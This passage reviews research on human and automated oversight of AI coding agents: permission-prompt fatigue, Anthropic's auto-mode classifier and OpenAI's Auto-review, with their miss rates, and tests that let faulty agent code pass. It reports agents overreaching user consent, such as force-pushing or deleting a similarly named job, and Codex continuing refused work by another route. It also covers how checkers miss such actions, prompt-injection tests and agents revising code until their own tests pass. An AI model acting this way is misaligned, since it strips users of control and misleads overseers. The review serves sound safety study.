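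In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an office assistant, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told the assistant to send an auditor only summary totals. The assistant copied raw invoice rows into a file and then asked to send it to the auditor, an approved recipient. Participants who saw a conventional prompt, which only briefly described the next action, refused 45% of the unsafe requests.

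| Study | Bad actions among the prompts | What the prompt showed | Bad actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session | A command | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | A short description | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | A plain-language description | 60% |

The rarity of bad requests probably explains part of the difference. Participants who meet a bad request every two or three prompts learn to look for the next one, whereas Anthropic's testers had no reason to expect any. People searching for targets in laboratory studies also missed more of them when targets were rare. But these studies also differed in their tasks, participants and what counted as bad. Some of Yan's participants may have welcomed the overreach. Participants approved an unrequested phone call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's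 travels only 21% of the time.

Hossain and colleagues also tested a prompt that added the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps. Participants who saw it approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, compared with 55% for those who saw the conventional prompt. Their median decision took 39 seconds, compared with 16. Participants with the conventional prompt therefore approved many unsafe requests because they lacked information that closer reading would not have given them. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each group had 20 people and the researchers hadn't registered the analysis in advance.

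This explanation fits Anthropic's testers less well if the danger was as clear from the command as Anthropic says. But it may apply to many real prompts, because developers can't see from a command like `python3 setup.py` what damage it can do.

In Anthropic's experiment, every tester saw many prompts, and none saw a checker's warning with the dangerous command. The result therefore describes people who must approve many mostly harmless actions without help. People might do better if they reviewed only the actions a checker had flagged.

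Yan's experiment partly tests this idea. For a second group of 44 people, a language model approved eight harmless actions by itself and left the other ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. This group approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that judged all 18 actions. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that removing harmless prompts helped. However, the prompts didn't mention that a model had singled out these actions, and 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes are probably too few to tire anyone.

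### What developers say they do

Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's experiment suggests, though many admit to skimming. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default, with more than one answer allowed. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring once the requests all looked similar.

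Some of this carelessness is selective. About 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they do, an overall approval rate wouldn't show it, because routine requests greatly outnumber the ones they worry about. But a developer who skims may not notice that a request is unusual, and people can't report what they failed to notice.

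The interviewed developers also mentioned time pressure. One complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool, and another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a real preference. A tool that learned from past clicks which commands to allow could therefore permanently allow commands that a user approved only because they were tired or rushed.

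Even a refusal may not do what the user intends. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but continued the work in a different way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limits that the refusals were meant to set. Refusing a single command doesn't show whether the user objects to that command or to the whole approach.

A second survey asked the same developers how careful they were with both code and actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers from 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The survey asked how often they approved each of seven kinds of action without close review, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands.

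| Developers | Often approved at least one kind of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Reviewed less of the code carefully | 65 of 97 (67%) |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Knew of none | 20 of 46 (43%) |

The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance, so careful code reviewers were not clearly more careful with the agent's actions. This may be because the two jobs require different skills. A code reviewer examines a finished change and can return to it later, whereas somebody answering a prompt has to predict a command's effects in the middle of other work. Those effects may never appear in the code. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited the agent's actions, so most would have had no second chance to notice a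 bad one.

One review habit, inspecting diffs, was associated with more care. Diffs show the lines that a change adds and removes, and developers who inspected them less often approved four kinds of action without checking, including running destructive commands and reading secret files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. It's also possible that developers who read diffs are more careful in general.

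The 61% is less alarming than it sounds because it includes every developer who often approved even one kind of action without close review. Someone who approved every web request without looking but studied all other prompts would count. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

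More surprisingly, developers who knew of incidents were more likely to often approve prompts without close review, though we might expect bad news to make people cautious. Heavy users of agents probably hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, but the link remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The odds of often approving without close review were 2.8 times as high among those who knew of an incident, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 5.8. Workload and the type of project could still explain the link, and the survey can't show whether people learned of the incidents before or after they formed their habits.

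At the least, these answers are no evidence that warning developers about incidents will make them read prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported approving more without close review for six of the seven kinds of action.

Respondents showed some concern about risk. In the survey, 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, making this the most common safeguard. That safeguard does little to protect a developer who approves the actions without looking. But Wu and colleagues didn't ask about allow-rules, so some respondents may have used them to approve routine actions in advance and saved their attention for the other prompts.

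### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Some developers stop approving individual actions because they prefer to watch the agent work. In its February usage study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

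Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers likewise said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

Other explanations fit the figures too. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may only reflect users finding the setting they preferred. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The data cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

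The rise in interruptions may also be partly a side effect of automatic approval. A user who sees a permission prompt can stop or redirect Claude Code by refusing. Without prompts, the user can only stop it midway by interrupting, so the same amount of supervision would produce more interruptions.

Interruptions are weak evidence that people are watching for danger in particular. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions and found that the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the common reasons Anthropic lists concerns a dangerous command. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

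A developer who watches the agent can stop it and undo its edits if it has misunderstood the task, but a destructive command may finish before anyone has read it.

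## How well do automated action checks replace the user's approval?

Because users approve nearly every permission prompt, makers of coding agents have begun to let AI models decide which commands may run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the best-documented example in March 2026, as a research preview for teams. According to Anthropic's documentation, current versions of Claude Code start new terminal and code-editor sessions in auto mode by default on every plan. OpenAI released a similar check for Codex, called Auto-review, in April.

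### How auto mode decides

Auto mode always allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches. It also allows whatever the user's rules permit, except that it ignores the broadest rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most damaging commands bypass the action classifier. Edits to files in the project folder are allowed too, except for a few protected files. All other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and tasks that the agent hands to other agents.

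The classifier is a separate language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools. If the classifier saw the explanations, an agent could write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and the classifier might accept that claim. But without the removed text, the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. For example, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

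Anthropic also tested the classifier with more and less information than this. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool output made it worse at spotting overreach. When it saw only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The classifier therefore has to judge what the user permitted as well as what is dangerous.

The checker first runs a fast stage that leans towards blocking, then a slower stage that reasons about any action the first one flagged. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second is rarely needed.

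### Error rates and the problem of consent

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by employees' agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the number of harmless actions blocked from 85 to 4 per 1,000. But it can only overturn blocks, so every mistake it makes on a dangerous action lets that action through.

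The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on it.

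In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change). The agent then tries to force-push, which overwrites the code's history on the server, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

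According to the current documentation, the classifier is supposed to apply a strict standard for consent. Telling the agent "you can force-push" is not enough, because the user must also say which branch it may overwrite. An approval covers one action unless the user says otherwise. The documentation gives no figures for how often the classifier follows these rules. Anthropic has replaced the model behind the classifier and lengthened the list of actions it blocks, so the March error rates may no longer apply.

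A later test suggests some improvement against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, and then retested it. Anthropic reported in August that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This drop overstates the improvement because the total includes the attacks Anthropic had seen. Among the attacks Apollo had withheld, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Neither result measures how often the classifier misreads an ordinary user's consent.

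### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and instructs it to look for a safer way to proceed. The user gets a notification and can approve a retry, but the agent doesn't wait. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to permission prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. If no user is available, as in a scheduled overnight run, Claude Code originally ended the run when it reached either limit. It now withholds the blocked action and lets the agent continue.

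This means false alarms burden the user little, since most only make the agent retry once. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless classified actions to reach 20 false blocks. False blocks probably cluster, though, because repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks some fact about the user's systems, such as which servers belong to the company.

Sending alarms to the agent also avoids the alarm fatigue people develop when they have to answer every one, but it gives the user fewer occasions to look at the work. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, described running three or four sessions at once and checking in when necessary.

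Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. This fits poorly with a classifier whose misses mostly involve unclear consent. If the agent asked "Do you mean the branches on the server too?", the user could tell it what neither the agent nor the classifier can reliably guess.

We can't judge the classifier by how often it blocks something. At Gusto, a business software company, about 10% of session records since mid-May 2026 included a block. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. If a session contains 26 harmless classified actions and each has a 0.4% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one false block is about 10%. One Gusto engineer did say the blocks he had seen made sense.

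### A stress test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that made the user's general aim clear but left the details vague. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of task: deleting old branches, canceling jobs on a shared computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The wording ranged from "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a" to "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The requests also varied in how many items they might cover and whether they concerned a test system or a live one.

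For each request, the researchers defined in advance which items the user had authorized the agent to change. Other items with similar names were off limits. The agent worked in an isolated environment with simulated tools and attempted 253 actions that would change something. A language model then judged whether each action was authorized. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 44.

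| Actions | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| The 160 that the classifier examined | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| The 93 that it did not examine | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

The classifier never checked 51 of the 115 missed actions (44%) because auto mode allows their category without classification. It checked the other 64 and allowed them.

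Auto mode's classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorized actions it examined and 32% of the authorized ones, so overall, a block did not indicate whether the user had agreed to the action. Performance varied greatly by type of action. Auto mode stopped 15 of 32 unauthorized attempts to cancel cluster jobs and only six of 57 authorized ones. For service restarts, it stopped one of four unauthorized attempts and 13 of 40 authorized ones. Some of those 13 were repeats, because the agent retried blocked restarts one at a time.

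The classifier was more cautious with live systems than with test systems, as instructed. Its overall miss rate was lower for live systems (75% versus 88%), but its false-alarm rate was higher (35% versus 9%). Auto mode made little difference to the final results. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely with no checks and 32.8% in auto mode, a difference of four tasks.

Ji and colleagues caution against treating the 81% as the rate at which auto mode misses dangerous actions in normal use. They deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side, and their simulated systems made unexamined actions unusually consequential. They also tested only one agent model, ran each request once and used the version of auto mode available in April. Still, the test found that auto mode struggles to judge what a vague request permits, a weakness Anthropic had already reported. The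 miss rate was 70% for examined actions and 81% once unexamined actions were included, so a rate for examined actions alone can understate the user's risk.

A second independent test found a modest benefit. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 682 tasks in which a reasonable request would cause harm, such as leaking a password, if carried out carelessly. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. In another 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to run a tool that would secretly delete or overwrite a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without. The researchers used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, and ran the unguarded agent in different software, so the figures are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic sells.

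Some of these misses occur because, as with `python3 setup.py`, the command's text doesn't reveal its effects. The same command to clear out old files and rebuild a program can delete only temporary files in one project but source code in another. The researchers also built a checker that first runs each command in an isolated environment and records what changes. When this checker replaced auto mode's classifier, with the same models, the harm rates fell to 10.0% and 6.9%. A better classifier would have struggled to match those rates from the text alone.

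### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's evidence from actual use is more favorable to auto mode. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model rated how much harm each session's actions did and how explicitly the user had asked for them. A score of 7 on the 10-point harm scale meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's working database.

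Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action rated 7 or higher for severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested. This result is valuable because it concerns real harm in people's own projects, which neither the tester experiment nor the benchmarks could measure. But several other explanations could account for some or all of the gap.

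The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, including 63 seriously harmful ones that were all flagged, the modes would be equally safe. But if the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. This could happen if blocked actions made a session more likely to be flagged. Differences in flagging could also bias the comparison against auto mode.

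Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was still optional. In March, Anthropic had told them that auto mode was no substitute for careful review of high-stakes systems. Anyone who followed that advice did their riskiest work under manual approval, so mistakes in manual sessions were more likely to damage a live system. Manual sessions could also include more work by less capable agents, because auto mode doesn't support some older Claude models. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared similar tasks or the same models.

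The grading may also have made auto mode look safer than it was. The grading model had to determine whether the user had asked for each harmful action, which is the judgment that auto mode's classifier most often gets wrong. If the grader made the same mistakes, it would have counted as requested some of the harmful actions that the classifier wrongly let through. Anthropic doesn't report checking the grades against human judgments.

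A fairer comparison would randomly assign similar users to each mode and grade a sample of all their sessions. Without that, the production figures give some reason to think that auto mode is no worse than permission prompts as people were using them, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much better it is.

### How Codex's Auto-review compares

Codex relies more on a sandbox, a set of limits the computer enforces on what the agent can reach. By default, the agent can edit files and run commands in its workspace, but it can't use the network. It must request approval to go beyond those limits. Auto-review sends these requests to a second AI agent instead of the user.

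*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates how automated review worked inside OpenAI with a batch of 10,000 actions. The sandbox permitted 9,280 without review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

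The reviewer's 99% approval rate, like the approval rates of human users, doesn't show whether it approved the right things. OpenAI calculated the rate from requests that users had already approved, and if they approved some by reflex, the reviewer was not always correct to agree. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach, so it missed about 10%, compared with 17% for auto mode. The two companies used different cases, so these figures don't show which check is better.

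The two checks also differ in the information they use and how they handle repeated refusals. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says the reviewer can read tool output and the agent's messages to the user, both of which Anthropic hides from its classifier. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may still refuse it.

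Anthropic paid a company called Trajectory Labs to compare the products on prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file tries to take control of the agent. The company tried 72 attacks ten times each on several models:

| Agent | Successful attacks without an automated check | Successful attacks with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
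| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Auto mode had the better final result, but the Claude models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so it had almost nothing left to stop. Auto-review prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test therefore measures the models more than the checks. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

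Some developers would rather rely on the sandbox than on either check. When auto mode appeared, the programmer Simon Willison objected that AI-based protections can give different answers to the same question, and said he trusted fixed limits on files and network connections much more. Both companies partly agree. Trębacz and colleagues say people should not treat Auto-review as a security guarantee. Anthropic wrote in May that any defence based on probabilities will miss something, and that it has put most of its engineering effort into limiting what agents can reach. But a sandbox can't determine whether a user who gave the agent access to a database wanted a particular table deleted.

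### When should a person still approve by hand?

In its August announcement, Anthropic said that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, but advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. These statements are compatible only if the people doing that review are more careful than the average user.

In Manual mode, the user's approval replaces the classifier instead of adding to it. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 14% of dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Users who follow Anthropic's advice to use Manual mode would therefore lose most of the protection unless they were much more careful than the testers.

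Someone who switches to manual approval for one important job would plausibly review commands better than the people studied so far, because they know which system is at stake, see fewer routine prompts and will have to deal with any damage. They also know what they meant by the request, which the classifier most often gets wrong. But no published study has measured how many dangerous commands such reviewers catch on their own live systems. The advice to switch therefore rests on this reasoning, and the evidence for the classifier comes from people with less cause to be careful.

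Some experienced users already divide the work this way. A cloud engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks each action by hand when a session can change live infrastructure. The Nuro engineer does the same when the agent comments on colleagues' code. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic selected these customers to promote auto mode, so we can't tell from their accounts how common such caution is.

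Choosing a mode in advance also requires the user to recognize a high-stakes task before it starts. Several incidents in Anthropic's log began with ordinary requests. In one, a user said "cancel my job", a request for which few people would have switched to manual approval. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else.

Users can instead stay in auto mode and write rules that force a prompt for certain commands or forbid them. Nuro's engineers, for example, forbid commands that delete a folder and everything in it. With these rules, users don't have to predict which session will go wrong, but somebody still has to think of the dangerous command beforehand.

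## Do passing tests lead developers to accept faulty agent code?

A developer can test an agent's code before deciding whether to read it, and many read less of it when every test passes. In Meyer's terms this is reliance, and it makes sense only if code that passes is nearly always sound.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 and found that several treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. One always told the agent to run the tests and show the results, because results are easier to review than code. Another argued that people who took full responsibility for the tests could treat the agent's code as a black box. When the requirements changed, they would update the tests and have the agent rewrite all the code.

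Reading an agent's code is slow. Interviewees found the code harder to follow than code they had written themselves, and each time the agent fixed a problem, they felt they had to review everything again in case the fix had changed something else. Rerunning the tests, by contrast, takes almost no effort, and a failed test shows the developer where to look.

The interviewees knew that this shortcut is only as reliable as the tests, and not all of them took it. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, and most of the 17 gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews therefore can't show how common the shortcut is.

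Many scientists who write code don't check it with a test suite. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 527 written accounts of researchers using an AI tool for a programming task. About 53% mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Researchers' confidence in their checking had no reliable link to the checks they described. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and their own ability to do the task.

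### An experiment with faults that passed the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested whether people would find faults that automated checks had missed. They gave 36 participants six short Python tasks, such as totaling what each member of a club owed. For each task, participants asked a coding agent to write a function. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The function had to pass a set of checks before they could submit it. The researchers told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

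The researchers had decided in advance what the agent would produce. In two of the six tasks, its code was correct. In another two, the code had a "silent defect", which broke a requirement but passed the checks. In the other two, the code had an obvious fault, such as returning nothing, which made the checks fail and display a comment explaining the problem. Participants did one task of each type, saw how their three solutions had performed, and then did another three.

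They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result (39%). Some defects were much harder to find than others:

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Kept a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
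| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Listed members in only one of the classes they attended | 3 of 12 |
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 |

Participants who missed a defect seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect was missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for resolved ones (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round).

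Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they resolved and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a full point higher for the one they resolved. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people used the scale differently.

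Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The longer time includes fixing the fault and testing the fix, so the difference doesn't mean that another five minutes of checking would have found the missed defects. The tasks that took longest also didn't have the best results. Participants spent about six minutes on the billing task, which had the highest success rate, and nearly nine on the class-times task, where only one person succeeded.

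### How participants missed the defects

Few participants relied on the required checks alone. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some further checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did in each case, and their counts show what went wrong for the 43 defects that participants failed to resolve:

| What the participant did | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
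| Checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it correctly | 4 |

The billing task shows why general checking often failed. The code ignored refunds, but it still gave the right answer on the supplied example and would have passed even a sensible test with a canceled charge. Asking the agent to check its work might not have exposed the mistake either. Participants running the code could see the defect only by trying something like a charge followed by an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero.

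More than half of the unresolved defects were therefore missed by people who did extra checking that was unlikely to reveal the problem. This gave them more passing results but little more evidence that the code was correct. Some also delegated the checking to the agent. One participant asked the agent to write tests and then ran them, which helps only if the tests cover the requirement that the agent got wrong.

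Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience with AI agents did no better than others.

### Did the passing checks mislead people?

The experiment can't show how many of these defects participants missed because the checks passed, since nobody worked without checks. People without checks might have missed just as many because the code looked plausible. The tasks with obvious faults aren't a fair comparison, because those faults were cruder and came with an explanation. A better test would give two groups code with the same silent defects and show passing checks to only one group.

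Some participants said the passing results had influenced them. One assumed the solution was correct once the test cases and checks passed, despite the earlier warning. Another put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, and expected to check more carefully when the stakes were high.

The checks were also weak evidence in this experiment. Four of each participant's six tasks started with faulty code. The checks passed two of those four, along with both correct pieces, so only half of the code that passed was correct (a negative predictive value of 50%). Participants didn't know this in advance, and someone used to much better test suites could reasonably have expected a pass to be stronger evidence.

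Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. They did extra checking about as often in both rounds, and their confidence barely changed, but they recognized more of the defects in the second. One participant, who had felt sure of all three solutions, checked more thoroughly after learning that one had failed, in case the tasks contained traps. The improvement is consistent with people having trusted the checks too much at first, but practice could also explain it.

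An obvious failure may also have made people briefly more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. Based on research on the first-failure effect, we would expect closer monitoring after a failure, and a success may have restored participants' trust.

This result is fragile because the 11 cases came from only six people. Overall, participants resolved about four in ten silent defects, whether the defects came before or after an obvious failure. If the failure had made people more careful and that effect had then worn off, we would expect the success rate to return to about 39%, not fall to 9%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

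Developers could be better or worse at catching faults in everyday work than in the experiment. They usually know their own project and have to deal with its faults later. But they also review changes that span many files, and faults are probably much rarer than in the experiment, which makes them easier to miss.

### How often is passing code wrong?

Relying on tests is riskier when more of the code that passes is faulty. Most of the evidence on how often passing code is faulty comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a description of a problem and the project's code, then produces a patch, a set of changes meant to solve the problem. An automated grader then runs selected tests from the project. Developers wrote many of these tests to confirm that their own fix worked, so they may miss mistakes in a different fix.

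*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The code had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail if the password was stored as a number. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django task in which the tests check the output of one function but never run a later step that uses it. A patch can pass those tests without making the change that the later step needs.

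Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All of these patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

Another audit, reviewed in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), found a lower rate. It covered 877 patches from three AI systems, all of which had passed a selection of the developers' tests. When the researchers ran all the available developer tests, 68 patches failed (7.8%). They also compared each patch's behavior with that of the official fix on newly generated inputs, and flagged 260 patches as suspicious. Most of these had passed the full set of developer tests. The researchers examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but couldn't decide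 about the other 51.

If between 8% and 20% of passing patches are faulty, the tests' negative predictive value is between 80% and 92%. A developer who merged every passing patch without reading it would merge a faulty one about once every five to 13 patches. In the earlier invented example with a 1% base rate, the rate was about one in 940.

The true rate is uncertain partly because stronger tests can reject good code. Before their main evaluation, Yu and colleagues found that some of their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the official fix. They revised or removed those tests, but others like them may remain. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the newer benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, found that some tests required details the task never mentioned, while others were so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. Weak tests affected 4.1%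 of tasks according to an agent-assisted review and 9.4% according to human engineers. These are shares of tasks, so they don't measure how many passing patches were faulty.

### Would the project's maintainers accept it?

Code can work and still be unfit to merge, for example because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organization METR recruited four open-source maintainers, who decide what code enters their projects, to review 296 patches by AI agents. The maintainers came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all the patches had passed the automated grader, and METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

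Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a 34% rate counted as 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests.

Their reasons were that some patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written, so the 50% is not an estimate of how much passing code is faulty. The agents also couldn't respond to comments, unlike human contributors, who normally can. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so more recent agents may do better.

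The maintainers rejected many of the patches even though METR had told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. A pass evidently doesn't stop experts from finding fault with code when they know the project and are paid to review it. Knowing about the pass may still have made the maintainers more lenient. METR can't rule this out, because it had no comparison group that wasn't told.

### When AI writes the tests

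People wrote most of the tests in these benchmarks, but agents often write tests for their own code. If an agent misreads a requirement, its tests can contain the same mistake. For example, an agent that wrongly leaves refunds out of a total might write a test that expects that total, and its faulty code would pass.

Wu, Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which two AI models wrote patches for 449 tasks and an automated system wrote tests for the patches. The models could then revise their patches using the test results. Afterwards, the researchers ran other tests they had kept back.

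| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the AI-written tests at first | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, patches that failed the withheld tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Patches that passed the AI-written tests after revision | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, patches that failed the withheld tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision gave each model 22 more patches that passed the AI-written tests, but the number that also passed the withheld tests rose by only eight for Claude and nine for GPT-4o. Revision therefore produced slightly more good patches but made a pass a less reliable sign of one. This matters because coding agents routinely revise their work until the tests pass. Other ways of revising might give better results than the one in this experiment, and both models are old by current standards.

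*SWEPatchTest* (2026) examines AI-written tests more directly, using 619 tasks and a large collection of correct and incorrect patches. In the best configuration, the tests failed on the original code and passed on the official fix in 59% of tasks. Only 9% of tasks had tests that also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one in the sample. One wrong verdict was enough to disqualify a whole test suite, so most verdicts could still have been right. The study also relied on the official tests to determine which patches were correct, and those tests are sometimes wrong too.

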